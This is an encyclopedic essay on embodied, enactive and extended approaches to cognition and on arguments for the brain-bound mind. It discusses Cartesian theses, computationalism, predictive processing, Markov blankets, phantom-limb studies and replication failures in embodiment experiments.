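# Embodied, enactive and dynamical approaches to cognition and their challenge to the brain-bound mind

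## The Cartesian picture of mind and its modern successor

Embodied, enactive and dynamical approaches to cognition are a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science on which brain, body and environment jointly carry out perceiving, remembering and thinking. They compete with the more familiar brain-bound view, on which the senses send signals to the brain, and the brain works out what is out there and what to do about it, then sends commands to the muscles. People who hold the brain-bound view place mental processes wholly in the brain and treat the body and the world as outside causes of them.

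Critics of the brain-bound view often call it Cartesian, after René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher who held that the mind is an immaterial thing distinct from the body. Hardly any psychologist or neuroscientist today believes in an immaterial mind, so the label makes sense only if Descartes's view had several parts and later scientists dropped just the immaterial mind.

### Four theses

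Zahidi (2018) makes this argument in *How to Leave Descartes Behind* and divides the classical Cartesian view into four theses: the mind is immaterial, self-sufficient, self-contained and representational.

Self-sufficiency concerns how a mind develops over time. On this thesis, a newborn could in principle acquire an adult's mental capacities by natural maturation, with no other people, language or culture around it. Such a mind might be poorer than most, but it would have the essential features of a human mind. Self-containment concerns a mind at a single moment and holds that it can work without relying on anything outside itself. People who hold these theses accept that a thinker must eat and breathe, but they deny that the mind depends on any further dealings with its surroundings. Philosophers often imagine a brain in a vat, kept alive and fed the signals a body would normally supply.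 Zahidi takes the popularity of such stories as a sign of how natural both theses seem.

According to the third thesis, the mind is closed in on itself, so the Cartesian picture has to explain how it can know about the world. The fourth thesis is that the mind knows outside things through inner ideas that stand for them. The mind starts from sensory impressions and builds up its knowledge by transforming them according to rules.

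Zahidi assembles this list from recent philosophers such as Tyler Burge, Fred Dretske and Mark Rowlands and cites no text by Descartes, so it is better read as a sketch of a tradition than as scholarship about one man. Zahidi also wants to promote an alliance between enactivism and a group of Soviet Marxist philosophers. Still, the list is useful because it separates theses that are lumped together under the word "Cartesian". From here on, "the Cartesian picture" means the last three theses, to which Descartes added the first.

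### Representation, content and vehicle

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, uses the example of a cab coming towards you, which you either avoid or hail. The cab is in the street and whatever guides your legs is inside you, so we need to explain how the cab can affect what you do. A popular answer is that you are in a state that is about the cab. The content of that state is what must be true for the state to be accurate, which here is that a cab is approaching.

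The possibility of error matters a great deal here. If a hidden red lamp shines on a white wall, people will take the wall to be red, and the content of their state will be false. Tree rings are a harder case. Their number correlates with the tree's age, so a forester can read the age off them, yet most philosophers wouldn't count them as representations in the full sense. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, reports the usual reason: rings, like smoke from a fire, cannot misrepresent anything. Martínez argues instead that rings represent nothing to the tree because nothing in the tree reads them. This second reason seems stronger because, as Martínez also notes, a tree that has come through droughts and fires may have fewer rings than years, and a forester who counts them will then get the age wrong.

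The vehicle is the physical state or process that carries the content. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates this with a machine like a pocket calculator. When someone enters 2 and 3, the machine goes into two physical states, p₁ and p₂, which together cause a third, p₃. Under a suitable scheme of interpretation, p₁ stands for 2, p₂ for 3 and p₃ for 5. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents. All the causal interactions are among the vehicles, and the machine adds because these interactions correspond to the sums.

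### The mind as a computer in the head

Cognitive scientists began with the idea that computing means following a step-by-step procedure that requires no ingenuity at any step. In school multiplication, for example, a pupil multiplies two digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries any other digit, and moves one column to the left. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made the idea exact by describing an imaginary machine. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step the scanner can write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell left or right. The machine's action and next state depend only on its present state and the symbol being scanned, and a finite table lists them for every combination. Turing argued that for any symbolic procedure a person can carry out with pencil and paper, some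 machine of this kind could reproduce it.

The computational theory of mind applies this to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* stresses that its proponents think the mind is literally a computing system, and that such a system can be built from neurons or silicon chips. They don't think it is a Turing machine, which has infinite memory and performs one operation at a time. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts suggested a model along these lines in 1943, and Hilary Putnam brought it into philosophy in the 1960s. In 1975 Jerry Fodor proposed that thinking is the rule-governed handling of sentences in an inner "language of thought". Inner words for John, Mary and loving combine into an inner sentence, and because the same words can combine in another order, anyone able to think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

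The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes theories of this sort as sharing a series of steps. The senses turn physical energy into a symbolic expression, and rules transform that expression to produce an output such as a spoken sentence, a solved problem or a three-dimensional view of the room. When the output is a movement, the steps are sensing, modeling, planning and acting.

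Egan describes a model of reaching, by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise (2005), that fits the sequence well. A person sits at a table, looks straight ahead and reaches for an object. The model breaks the task into three computations:

- h = f(θ). From the angles θ of the shoulder and elbow, along with other signals from the muscles, the brain computes where the hand is, h, in coordinates centred on the eyes.
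- d = t − h. It computes the target's position t from the retina and from the direction of the eyes and head, then subtracts. The result d is the distance and direction that the hand still has to travel.
- Δθ = g(d). It converts that visual plan into the changes in joint angle, Δθ, that will carry the hand there.

The muscles then move the arm, and the system keeps checking hand and target until d reaches zero. Shadmehr and Wise assign the three computations to three regions of the cortex. They treat these computations as continuous processes in networks of neurons, so their account involves no sentences in the head. But it divides the labour in the way that critics of Cartesian cognitive science describe. The arm supplies information about its angles and carries out the plan, and the brain does everything that looks like working something out.

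The computational theory usually comes with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap, whether it uses a spring or glue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the pain to stop, and wincing or moaning. If a certain kind of nerve activity plays that role in humans, then humans with that activity are in pain, and so is a Martian in which something made of silicon plays the same role. A state's causal role includes its relations to other mental states as well as to behaviour. For example, believing that it will rain leads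 people to take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry.

Functionalism is neutral about what minds are made of, so even an immaterial state could in principle play the role of pain. But most functionalists are materialists, because they think only physical states are likely to fill such roles. The definition also does not specify where those states must be, and some later writers used this to argue that a notebook could fill such a role, though functionalists had mostly assumed that the states were in the brain.

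### What cognitive science kept

According to Zahidi, then, cognitive science gave up the immaterial mind but kept the other three Cartesian theses. He has a good case for two of them, representation and self-containment. Dretske called the use of representations the mind's primary job, and Egan writes that most theorists of cognition accept some version of the idea. Cognitive science also still treats the mind as self-contained. Replacing Fodor's sentences with a neural network, in which simple units excite and inhibit one another without explicit rules, doesn't obviously change this. Some philosophers think that such networks still contain representations. Others deny it, but they too put the whole process inside the head. Rowlands, whom Zahidi quotes, calls this the unquestioned assumption that makes cognitive science Cartesian.

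The charge looks weakest on self-sufficiency. Zahidi reasons that if the mind is a biological organ, then genes ultimately determine how it matures and functions. This doesn't follow, because someone can hold that all thinking takes place in the brain and also that a brain will never think in words unless it grows up among speakers. Some computationalists, including Burge, also identify mental states partly by their relations to things outside the head. On their account, a state of the visual system is an estimate of an object's size partly because of how such states connect with real sizes in the world, and a perfect copy of the brain in different surroundings might not be estimating size at all. So one can accept the brain-bound view, including representations, without believing that a mind could become what it is on its own.

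### Parts and causes

Everyone in this debate accepts that the body and the world affect thinking. They disagree about whether the body and the world are parts of the process or only causes of it, which is the difference between constitution and causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on embodied cognition explains the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. For the brain-bound theorist, brain processes are like the baking powder, and the light that falls on the eye is like the oven. Many embodied theorists count the body, or some of its surroundings, as part of the process too.

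*4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026) gives a different example. A motor is constitutive of a car, while fuel is only a cause of its running, since a car with an empty tank is still a car. The paper defines constitution more strictly than the scone example requires, as a feature that the thing could not lack in any possible situation. Baking powder fails that test because a baker can raise a scone with bicarbonate of soda and buttermilk instead. It is part of this scone but not essential to scones in general. When somebody calls a notebook or a hand "constitutive" of thought, the relevant notion is the weaker one, of a part that helps to make up a thing. An argument that establishes this weaker claim may not establish the stricter one.

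### Where the opposition came from

Much of the opposition goes back to Maurice Merleau-Ponty and James Gibson, neither of whom had much to do with computers. Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher, belonged to phenomenology, the study of lived conscious experience. He argued that nobody can find a thinking subject in experience apart from a body and a world. Gibson, an American psychologist, held in books of 1966 and 1979 that a moving animal can pick up what it needs to know from patterns in the light, without inner inference. Neural networks also helped the opposition by showing that a system could compute without stored symbols and rules. Some researchers then found that the mathematics of dynamical systems could describe both the networks and the bodies attached to them. Zahidi also includes American pragmatism, Wittgenstein and the "ordinary language" philosophy of Gilbert Ryle among the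 opposition's sources.

Embodied and embedded approaches began to appear in cognitive science in the 1980s. In 1991 Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch published *The Embodied Mind*, which drew on Buddhist thought and Merleau-Ponty and gave the enactive approach its name. Andy Clark and David Chalmers published "The Extended Mind" in 1998. The umbrella term "4E cognition", for embodied, embedded, extended and enactive, came out of academic meetings in 2006 and 2007.

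Newen and Gallagher distinguish embodied, embedded, extended and enactive cognition using the example of a blind person navigating with a white cane. The skill is embodied if it depends on the body as well as the brain, so that someone whose arm became shorter would have to relearn how to use the cane. It is embedded if the surroundings causally support it, as raised markings at a street crossing do. It is extended if something outside the body, here the cane, is part of the process rather than just an aid to it. It is enactive if perceiving the street consists partly in actively exploring it with the cane and finding new possibilities for action.

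Many theorists regard the four approaches as a package, Newen and Gallagher report, but the connections between them are loose. The weak form of the embodied thesis is only that brain areas for movement and sensation help with abstract tasks such as understanding the verb "kick", and a defender of the brain-bound mind can accept that without changing their view. The philosopher Robert Rupert defends embedded cognition as a reason to reject extended cognition, arguing that tools can lighten the brain's load without being parts of the mind. Members of the movement also disagree about representation, which some want to reform and others want to remove from the explanation of basic cognition.

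These approaches share an opponent more than a doctrine. Shapiro (2007), in *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, described the field by its emphasis on the body's role in cognition and then conceded that "saying more beyond this vague claim is difficult". In a later textbook, Shapiro observes that standard cognitive science is easier to define because it is explicitly committed to algorithms that work on symbols. Zahidi proposes a slogan for the other side, that to understand the mind one "cannot" do away with the environment, and points out that its supporters mean different things by "cannot". Some mean that the environment's causal influence is too important to leave out, while others mean that interaction with the environment is part of what a mind is. Computationalists have to resist the second claim, but they can accept the first with little difficulty because their models already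 take in sensory signals and send out motor commands, and the reaching model corrects itself as the arm moves.

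## The case that the mind is in the brain

### The inverse problem

Computationalists can grant that the world influences thinking, but they still need a reason to place the thinking itself in the brain. Much of that reason comes from vision. The eye's lens casts a flat image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Geometry and optics are enough to work out the image from a given scene, but recovering the scene from the image is much harder because infinitely many scenes could produce the same image. Vision scientists call this the inverse problem.

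Size is the simplest case, since a disc 10 centimetres across, seen from one metre away, casts an image of the same size as a 20-centimetre disc at two metres. Shades of grey raise the same difficulty, because the light that reaches the eye from a surface is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. White paper that reflects 80 per cent of a dim light of 50 units sends out 40 units, and so does grey paper that reflects 40 per cent of a light of 100 units, so nobody can work out both the lighting and the fraction reflected from those 40 units alone.

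Yet people usually see one scene, and usually the right one. *Book Review* (2017), a piece on the blog Slate Star Codex about the philosopher Andy Clark's theory of perception, lists some of what the visual system has to settle at a glance: where the light comes from, which dark patches are shadows, and what shape and reflectance each object has. Since the image leaves all this open, something else must close it, and the usual candidate is stored knowledge of which scenes are likely. Bayes's rule shows where that knowledge enters:

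P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

The probability of a scene, given the image, depends on how well the scene would account for the image and on how probable the scene was beforehand. White paper in dim light and grey paper in bright light account for the image equally well, so only their prior probabilities can separate them. If the first arrangement is three times as common in this sort of room, it is three times as probable given the image. The light reaching the eye doesn't carry that ratio. The perceiver must have acquired it through experience or evolution, and the brain seems the obvious place for it.

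The argument works best for a single eye that doesn't move. Someone who steps sideways gets a second image, in which the nearer disc shifts further than the more distant one, and Gibson built a theory of perception on changes of this kind. Movement removes a lot of the ambiguity but may not remove all of it, since the shift reveals the distance only if the disc itself has stayed still.

### The bottleneck

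Even if perception needs stored knowledge, the body and the world might take part in perceiving too. A common argument for leaving them out is that they can affect the mind only by affecting the brain. A bang in the street changes your thoughts only if it moves the air in your ear, which makes the auditory nerve fire, which changes your brain. If this chain is broken anywhere before the brain, the bang makes no difference to you, and if someone stimulates the nerve directly, you will hear something even in a silent street. Proponents conclude that the brain's activity is the mind's activity and that everything outside the brain is only a cause of it.

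Kirchhoff and Kiverstein report in *The Markov Blanketed Mind* that David Chalmers, who helped to invent the idea of the extended mind, regards a version of this thought as the hardest challenge to the idea that consciousness could extend beyond the head. The challenge is that perception and action look like the mind's interfaces with the world, and "what precedes perception and what follows action is not truly mental".

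But there are bottlenecks inside the brain as well. The visual areas at the back of the cortex affect a decision only through the signals they send to the areas that make it. If acting through a bottleneck were enough to make something a mere cause of mental activity rather than part of the mind, the visual areas would not be part of the mind either. So a brain-bound theorist needs another reason to draw the mind's boundary at the edge of the nervous system. One possible reason is that brains can produce experiences of a body part that is not there.

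### Stimulated brains and missing hands

In the 1930s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied weak currents to the exposed cortex of patients who were awake during surgery. When he stimulated primary somatosensory cortex, a strip that runs from the top of the brain down each side, patients felt tingling in particular parts of the body that nobody had touched. This strip contains a map of the body. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* describes how neighbouring body parts have neighbouring patches of cortex, down to the individual fingers.

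Many people who lose an arm still feel it, and can feel themselves moving its fingers. Stimulating the cortex or the peripheral nerves can also bring on these phantom sensations. For decades, most neuroscientists thought that the cortex's map of the body changed drastically after an amputation. In monkeys that had lost the input from a limb, the cortex that used to serve the limb began to respond to body parts next to it on the map, such as the face, and early brain scans of human amputees seemed to show the same change. If the face does take over the hand's territory, the map depends heavily on continuing signals from the hand.

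Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, found evidence against this. They asked amputees to move their phantom fingers and could still make out a map in the brain of the separate fingers, decades after the amputation. But they had no scans from before the amputations, so they couldn't tell whether it was the same map.

In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults twice before they lost an arm and again three and six months afterwards. One came back for another scan after a year and a half, and another after five years. Sixteen people with both arms had four scans over six months, which gave a measure of how much the brain's maps of the body vary without an amputation. In the scanner everyone moved one finger at a time, pursed their lips or curled their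 toes on cue. After the operation the three amputees tried to move their missing fingers. These attempts activated the sensorimotor cortex in a way that imagined movements did not, and muscles in what remained of the arm contracted, so the amputees were doing more than imagining the movements.

The maps barely changed. Each finger's activity pattern six months after the operation correlated with its earlier pattern at 0.68 to 0.91. The researchers also trained a program to tell the fingers apart using scans from before the amputation, then tested it on the phantom fingers. It was right 90 per cent of the time for the first person after a year and a half, 67 per cent for the second after five years, and 89 per cent for the third after six months, all above chance. The second person had poor control of the hand even before losing it. Activity for the lips did not spread into the hand's territory.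 Schone and colleagues also found similar maps in 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

The sample is very small. The team approached 18 candidates over seven years and could complete the procedure with only three. In some comparisons, the fingers also seemed to have become slightly harder to tell apart. Still, a before-and-after comparison is much better evidence than anyone had previously, and it counts against large-scale takeover of the region by the face, at least in adults. Schone and colleagues conclude that the region does more than passively relay signals from the body, and that input from elsewhere in the brain can maintain the map.

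This supports the brain-bound view, since it is good evidence that someone can have a vivid sense of moving a finger without having the finger. It is weaker evidence that no body is needed, because these people still had muscles that contracted when they tried to move the missing finger. It doesn't support the Cartesian idea of self-sufficiency, because all three had used their hands for years before losing them. Ned Block has argued that the body's contribution to conscious experience is only causal, but phantom limbs alone don't establish this.

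### Perception as prediction

Phantom limbs suggest that the brain maintains a model of the body. According to the theory of predictive processing, it maintains a model of everything, and perceiving means keeping that model in line with the senses. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed much of the mathematics. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy explains the idea's appeal in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016). A brain can test its model by comparing the signals the model predicts with the signals that arrive. It can't compare the model with the world directly, because that would require a second way of accessing the world.

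Suppose you pick up a box that you take to weigh 10 kilograms. Your brain predicts a certain strain in your arms (unconsciously, and about the present more than the future). The strain that you actually feel fits a box of 14 kilograms, so there is a prediction error of 4. In the simplest version of the theory, the brain then revises its estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (input − prediction)

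The number k is the precision of the input divided by the sum of the precisions of the input and the old estimate, so it lies between 0 and 1. Precision is the inverse of variance and measures how reliable a signal is. If the two are equally precise, k is ½ and the new estimate is 12 kilograms. If the input is only a third as precise as the old estimate, k is ¼ and the new estimate is 11 kilograms. Hohwy explains attention as the brain giving more weight to errors it expects to be precise.

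A brain would have to do this at many levels at once. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and passes upwards only what it failed to predict. Low levels deal with fast changes, such as a flicker at an edge, and higher levels with slower regularities, such as the presence of a box. In *Embodied Prediction*, Clark counts the upward flow of errors among the theory's most provocative claims, because most people would expect the senses to send up a description of the scene. The downward predictions supply the stored knowledge that the inverse problem seemed to require.

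The brain can get rid of a prediction error by revising its model or by acting. To raise your arm, your brain predicts the signals that your muscles and joints would send if the arm were already up. The prediction is false at first, and reflex circuits in the spinal cord contract the muscles until it comes true. On this account, the brain calculates only the sensations that the movement should produce, whereas in Shadmehr and Wise's model of reaching it calculates motor commands.

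Hohwy assumes that the theory is true and asks what would follow, but he also points to growing evidence for it from brain imaging, computer models and perceptual experiments. Some of that evidence supports only part of the theory, because neurons can be very good at picking up statistical patterns in their input without modelling the hidden causes of those patterns.

### Hohwy's sealed mind

Hohwy argues that if the theory is true, the mind is shut in behind its own evidence. Suppose you see a footprint in the snow and conclude that a burglar left it. The burglar explains the footprint, which is in turn your evidence for the burglar. This circle is harmless until somebody suggests that hoaxers made the print. You can't rule that out by appealing to the burglar, because the print is your only evidence for him, so you need independent evidence.

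All of a brain's evidence about the world comes through the senses, and it has no independent way to check that evidence. This creates what Hohwy calls an evidentiary boundary, and the brain can only infer what lies beyond it. It follows that nobody can rule out being a brain in a vat, fed false signals by an evil scientist. Hohwy accepts this consequence, though many philosophers would take it as a sign that his theory had gone wrong somewhere.

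Hohwy then uses the boundary to locate the mind. It begins at the sensory receptors and ends where the brain delivers its predictions about movement, mainly in the spinal cord. The muscles, heart and gut are outside it, and in principle as hidden from us as distant galaxies. People can handle their own bodies only because their brains model them, just as they can find a phone in a drawer only because their brains model the phone and the drawer. Hohwy still thinks the body matters, because without it the brain could revise its predictions but never act to make them true. In a more recent book, *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), he develops this idea into a general account of meaning and existence.

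The doubtful step is the inference that whatever lies outside the boundary of my evidence is not part of my mind. If I have to look in my notebook to find out what it says, the notebook is outside that boundary, but it could still be part of the process by which I remember an address. Hohwy concedes that this is conceivable but finds it unattractive, because a second boundary around the person and the notebook would give us two overlapping agents where we thought there was one. Michael Anderson rejects the argument at an earlier point. In *Of Bayes and Bullets*, he argues that the sealed mind comes from Hohwy's model of perception and not from predictive processing, which is also compatible with other models of perception.

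### Markov blankets

Hohwy also puts the boundary in mathematical terms, as a Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for networks of variables joined by arrows. A Markov blanket for a variable X is a set of other variables that, once you know them, make everything else in the network useless for predicting X:

P(X | blanket, everything else) = P(X | blanket)

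The blanket consists of X's parents (the variables with arrows into X), its children (the variables with arrows from X), and the children's other parents.

In a simple network about rain, the month affects whether it rains, rain or a sprinkler can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement makes people slip. The Markov blanket for rain contains the month, the pavement and the sprinkler. Suppose that it rains on three April days in ten, that the sprinkler runs on half of all days regardless of the weather, and that the pavement is wet whenever either has happened. The probability of rain on an April day with a wet pavement is then 0.3 ÷ 0.65, or about 46 per cent. It rises to 100 per cent if you learn that the sprinkler was off and falls to 30 per cent if you learn that it was on, so the sprinkler has to be in the blanket. Once you know that the pavement was wet, learning that somebody slipped doesn't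 change the probability of rain, so slipping is outside the blanket.

Friston applies the idea to living things by dividing the blanket into sensory states and active states. The outside affects the inside only through the sensory states, and the inside affects the outside only through the active ones. In Hohwy's statistical version of the bottleneck argument, the brain's sensory input and its output to the muscles form such a blanket. Once you know their states, information about the rest of the body and the world doesn't help you predict what the brain will do.

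### Whose blanket?

Clark accepts predictive processing but rejects the idea that the mind is sealed inside the brain. In *Busting out* (2017), he argues that a predictive brain can be one part of a larger cognitive circuit, and that the body and action can help to constitute our knowledge of the world. He answers Hohwy in more detail in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), where he points out that blankets come in layers. A cell has one, and so do an organ, an animal, and perhaps a spider together with its web. Finding a blanket around the brain therefore doesn't show that the mind ends there. Clark also finds something like a blanket in the enactivists' picture of a cell that makes its own membrane, although enactivists disagree about how far to follow Friston.

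Hohwy had seen part of this problem. Without the lowest level of the brain's hierarchy, the remaining levels still have their own boundary, so there is a smaller agent inside the agent, and a smaller one inside that. He suggests picking the system that best keeps its errors low over the long run, and thinks this will be the nervous system. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein apply the same test and arrive at the whole animal, and sometimes at the animal with its web or its notebook. They seem to have the better argument, at least for the whole animal, because no nervous system keeps its errors low for long without a heart and a gut. Hohwy himself names the organism in one passage and its nervous system in another.

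He also objects that the notebook doesn't exchange predictions and errors with the brain. Clark replies with a story about aliens who store some memories as fixed images, in a biological version of computer memory, and inspect them later. The stored images predict nothing, but most of us would count them as part of the aliens' memory. If so, a part of a predictive mind need not itself do any predicting.

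Clark thinks that which blanket we emphasise depends on what we want to explain. If he is right, blankets can't show that the notebook is outside the mind, but they can't show that it is part of the mind either.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Pearl's blankets are part of a model, and a modeller uses them to identify which variables can safely be ignored. Treating one as a physical boundary in the world requires extra premises, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that arguments about the mind depend mostly on those premises. In the rain network, the month, the pavement and the sprinkler do not physically surround the rain. If a modeller adds a variable for drops reaching the ground, between the rain and the wet pavement, then the pavement and the sprinkler are no longer in the blanket, although nothing about the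 weather has changed.

Facchin adds in *Extended Predictive Minds* that using Markov blankets to locate the mind is circular, because to choose the right blanket one must already have decided which system is the mind. It also makes internalism trivially true. If the mind is by definition whatever lies inside its blanket, it counts as "internal" even when the blanket encloses a notebook.

This removes one mathematical argument for locating the mind in the brain, but it doesn't show that the mind extends beyond the brain. Brain-bound theorists also have arguments that don't depend on Markov blankets. Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert, for instance, argue from kinds of process that, as far as anyone knows, take place only in brains.

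## Embodied cognition: whether concepts depend on the body

The body might shape our thoughts even if all thinking happens in the brain. Two people who agree that thinking happens there could therefore still disagree about whether a creature with a very different body could have the same thoughts as us.

In his textbook on embodied cognition, Shapiro sorts the movement's claims under three headings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows the same scheme:

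- Conceptualization: an organism's body limits which concepts it can acquire, so creatures with different bodies would understand the world differently.
- Replacement: cognitive science should give up symbols, inference and representation in favour of other tools.
- Constitution: the body, and perhaps some of the world, is part of the cognitive system.

Someone can accept conceptualization and reject the other two. Conceptualization is a claim about concepts, which are whatever allows a person to think about dogs, kicks or justice, even when none are present.

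### Metaphor and the upright body

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave an early argument for conceptualization in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). They start from the way people use metaphor to learn about unfamiliar things. A child who knows what a foot race is can use it to understand an election. Like runners, the candidates want to win, may tire if they start too fast, and sometimes try to trip each other up. But not every concept can come from an earlier one in this way, or nobody could acquire the first. Some concepts must therefore be basic, and Lakoff and Johnson trace these to the experience of moving a human body.

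Lakoff and Johnson's main example is the concept *up*. Humans stand erect, and almost every movement we make changes or maintains our position relative to the vertical. We also use *up* to think about abstract concepts such as happiness. English speakers say that their spirits rose, that a friend gave them a lift, or that they are feeling low. Shapiro quotes a thought experiment in which Lakoff and Johnson imagine a spherical being that lives outside any gravitational field, and ask what *up* could mean to it. They conclude that such a being might have a concept of happiness, but that it would differ from ours because the being wouldn't think of happiness as high.

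The argument has several gaps. It shows that some concepts don't come from metaphor, but those concepts could be innate, or come from watching things as much as from moving. The spherical being also differs from us in both its shape and its weightlessness. A round creature on Earth would see apples fall and might well have the concept *up*, in which case gravity matters more than the shape of the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also notes that there are no spherical beings to test.

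Even if Lakoff and Johnson are right, a computationalist may not have to object. Using one concept to understand another means applying part of the first concept's content to the second, and computational theories are about processes that respect content. Shapiro suggests that a traditional cognitive scientist could also explain bodily limits on concepts by supposing that the brain contains a symbolic representation of the body.

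### Concepts as re-enactments

In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou offered a more detailed theory, "perceptual symbol systems", which opposes the view that people think in arbitrary symbols. The English word "lake" doesn't resemble a lake, and Finnish speakers use "järvi" instead. In Fodor's language of thought, the inner symbol for a lake is arbitrary in the same way. Psychologists call such symbols amodal because they don't belong to sight, touch or any other sensory or motor system.

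John Searle and Stevan Harnad raised a problem for amodal symbols in the 1980s and 1990s. If each symbol is linked only to other symbols, it is hard to see how any of them could be about the world. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

Barsalou (2026), in *Grounded Cognition*, explains his alternative with the example of a dog. When you meet a dog, you see it, perhaps stroke it, and feel something about it. Your brain stores a record of the states of your visual, motor and emotional systems during the encounter. Later it can reactivate part of that record when no dog is present, which Barsalou calls a simulation. Records of many dogs accumulate, perhaps tied together by the word "dog", until you can use them to think about dogs in general. The simulation is only partial, so you don't hallucinate a dog, and your brain suppresses the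 motor activity before you reach out to stroke one.

Such a simulation isn't arbitrary, because it uses the same systems you use to perceive and interact with dogs. This also makes the concept depend on your body. How a dog looks depends partly on your eyes, and what you can do with it depends on your hands, so a creature with different eyes and no hands would store different records and form a different concept.

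Barsalou accepts that thought involves representations. A simulation stands for a dog when no dog is present, and he thinks that simulations can do what Fodor's inner sentences are meant to do, including combining simple concepts into complex ones. He disagrees with Fodor about the vehicles of thought, and argues that there is little, if any, compelling evidence for amodal symbols in the brain.

### Pans and pens

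If thinking about a pan partly re-enacts grasping it, then looking at a pan might get the hand ready to grasp. The psychologists Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis tested this in 1998. They showed people pictures of household objects and asked whether each one was the right way up or upside down. People answered by pressing a left button with the left index finger or a right button with the right index finger. The direction of the handle had nothing to do with the question, yet people answered faster when it pointed to the same side as the hand they used.

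This fits Barsalou's theory, but attention could also explain it. A handle that sticks out to the right may draw attention to the right, and people tend to respond faster on the side they are attending to. The people in the experiment were also looking at the pan, so their quicker responses may reflect how they see pans more than their concept of a pan.

In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. Some sentences described a movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and others a movement away ("You handed Art the pen"). In the first experiment, with 35 people, responses were 155 milliseconds faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described, a difference of almost 9 per cent of the average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. Researchers often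 cited this result as evidence that people understand a sentence by simulating the action it describes.

The effect has not held up. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a later version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, with Glenberg and Kaschak on the team. People listened to a sentence while holding down a button, then released it and pressed another button nearer to the body or further away. The team recruited 1,492 people and kept 1,278 after excluding those who were left-handed, made too many errors or knew too little English. Before collecting data, they decided to treat an effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible and to count only an effect above 100 milliseconds as consistent with the earlier findings.

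These are the average times that native English speakers took to release the first button, in milliseconds from the start of the sentence:

| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

Matching the sentence made responses one millisecond faster in the first row and one millisecond slower in the second. None of the 18 laboratories found a statistically significant effect. Their design was not identical to the one from 2002, but Megan Papesh had already run two close copies of the 2002 design and also found no effect.

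Morey and colleagues say that their failure to find the effect undermines confidence in experiments of this type, but has no clear implications for brain imaging or for experiments that measure motor activity in other ways, such as changes in how people swing their arms. That seems fair. Still, the original effect was one of the best-known results in the field, and it appeared in a small sample but vanished in a large one. Other small studies of the same kind deserve less trust until somebody has repeated them on this scale.

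### Why "kick" excites the motor cortex

In brain imaging studies, when people read "kick" or "punch", activity increases in the motor areas they use for kicking and punching. The neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller and others took this as evidence that motor activity is part of the meaning of an action word.

Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza proposed another reading in 2008. On their account, a person understands "kick" by using an amodal concept, and activation then spreads from that concept to whatever the brain associates with it, including the motor programme for moving a leg. Similarly, Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound they had learned to associate with food, but salivating was not part of hearing the sound.

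Philosophers make a related distinction between a concept and a conception. The concept of a bachelor is that of an unmarried man, while someone's conception of bachelors may include being young and fond of parties. Dropping the association with parties doesn't change what "bachelor" means. Similarly, knowledge of how to grip a pan may be part of our conception of pans without being part of the concept.

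Imaging alone can't distinguish between these accounts, because both predict activity in the motor cortex. But magnetic pulses to the motor areas can affect how well people understand action words, which suggests that the activity there is more than a by-product. This doesn't prove that the activity is part of the words' meaning, because if activation spreads from the concept to the motor areas, a disturbance there might spread back to the concept.

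In 2017, Pierce Edmiston and Gary Lupyan tested visual knowledge by asking people questions while interfering with their vision. Some questions, such as "Does a swan have a beak?", required knowing what swans look like. Others, such as "Does a swan lay eggs?", didn't. Visual interference made people worse at the first kind of question but not the second, so people probably use their visual systems to answer questions about appearance. The result gives less support to the view that the whole concept of a swan is a simulation, since people could still think about swans and their eggs despite the interference.

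### People who cannot simulate the action

A more direct test is to see whether people who lack the relevant motor or sensory abilities also lack the understanding. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* argues that if simulation is crucial for a task, people who can't simulate should do measurably worse, and if they do just as well, simulation isn't necessary for that task.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, applied this test to people born without upper limbs. Many psychologists had argued that we recognise other people's actions by unconsciously imitating them in our own motor systems. People who have never had hands cannot imitate a hand movement in this way, but they perceived and interpreted other people's hand actions as efficiently as anyone else.

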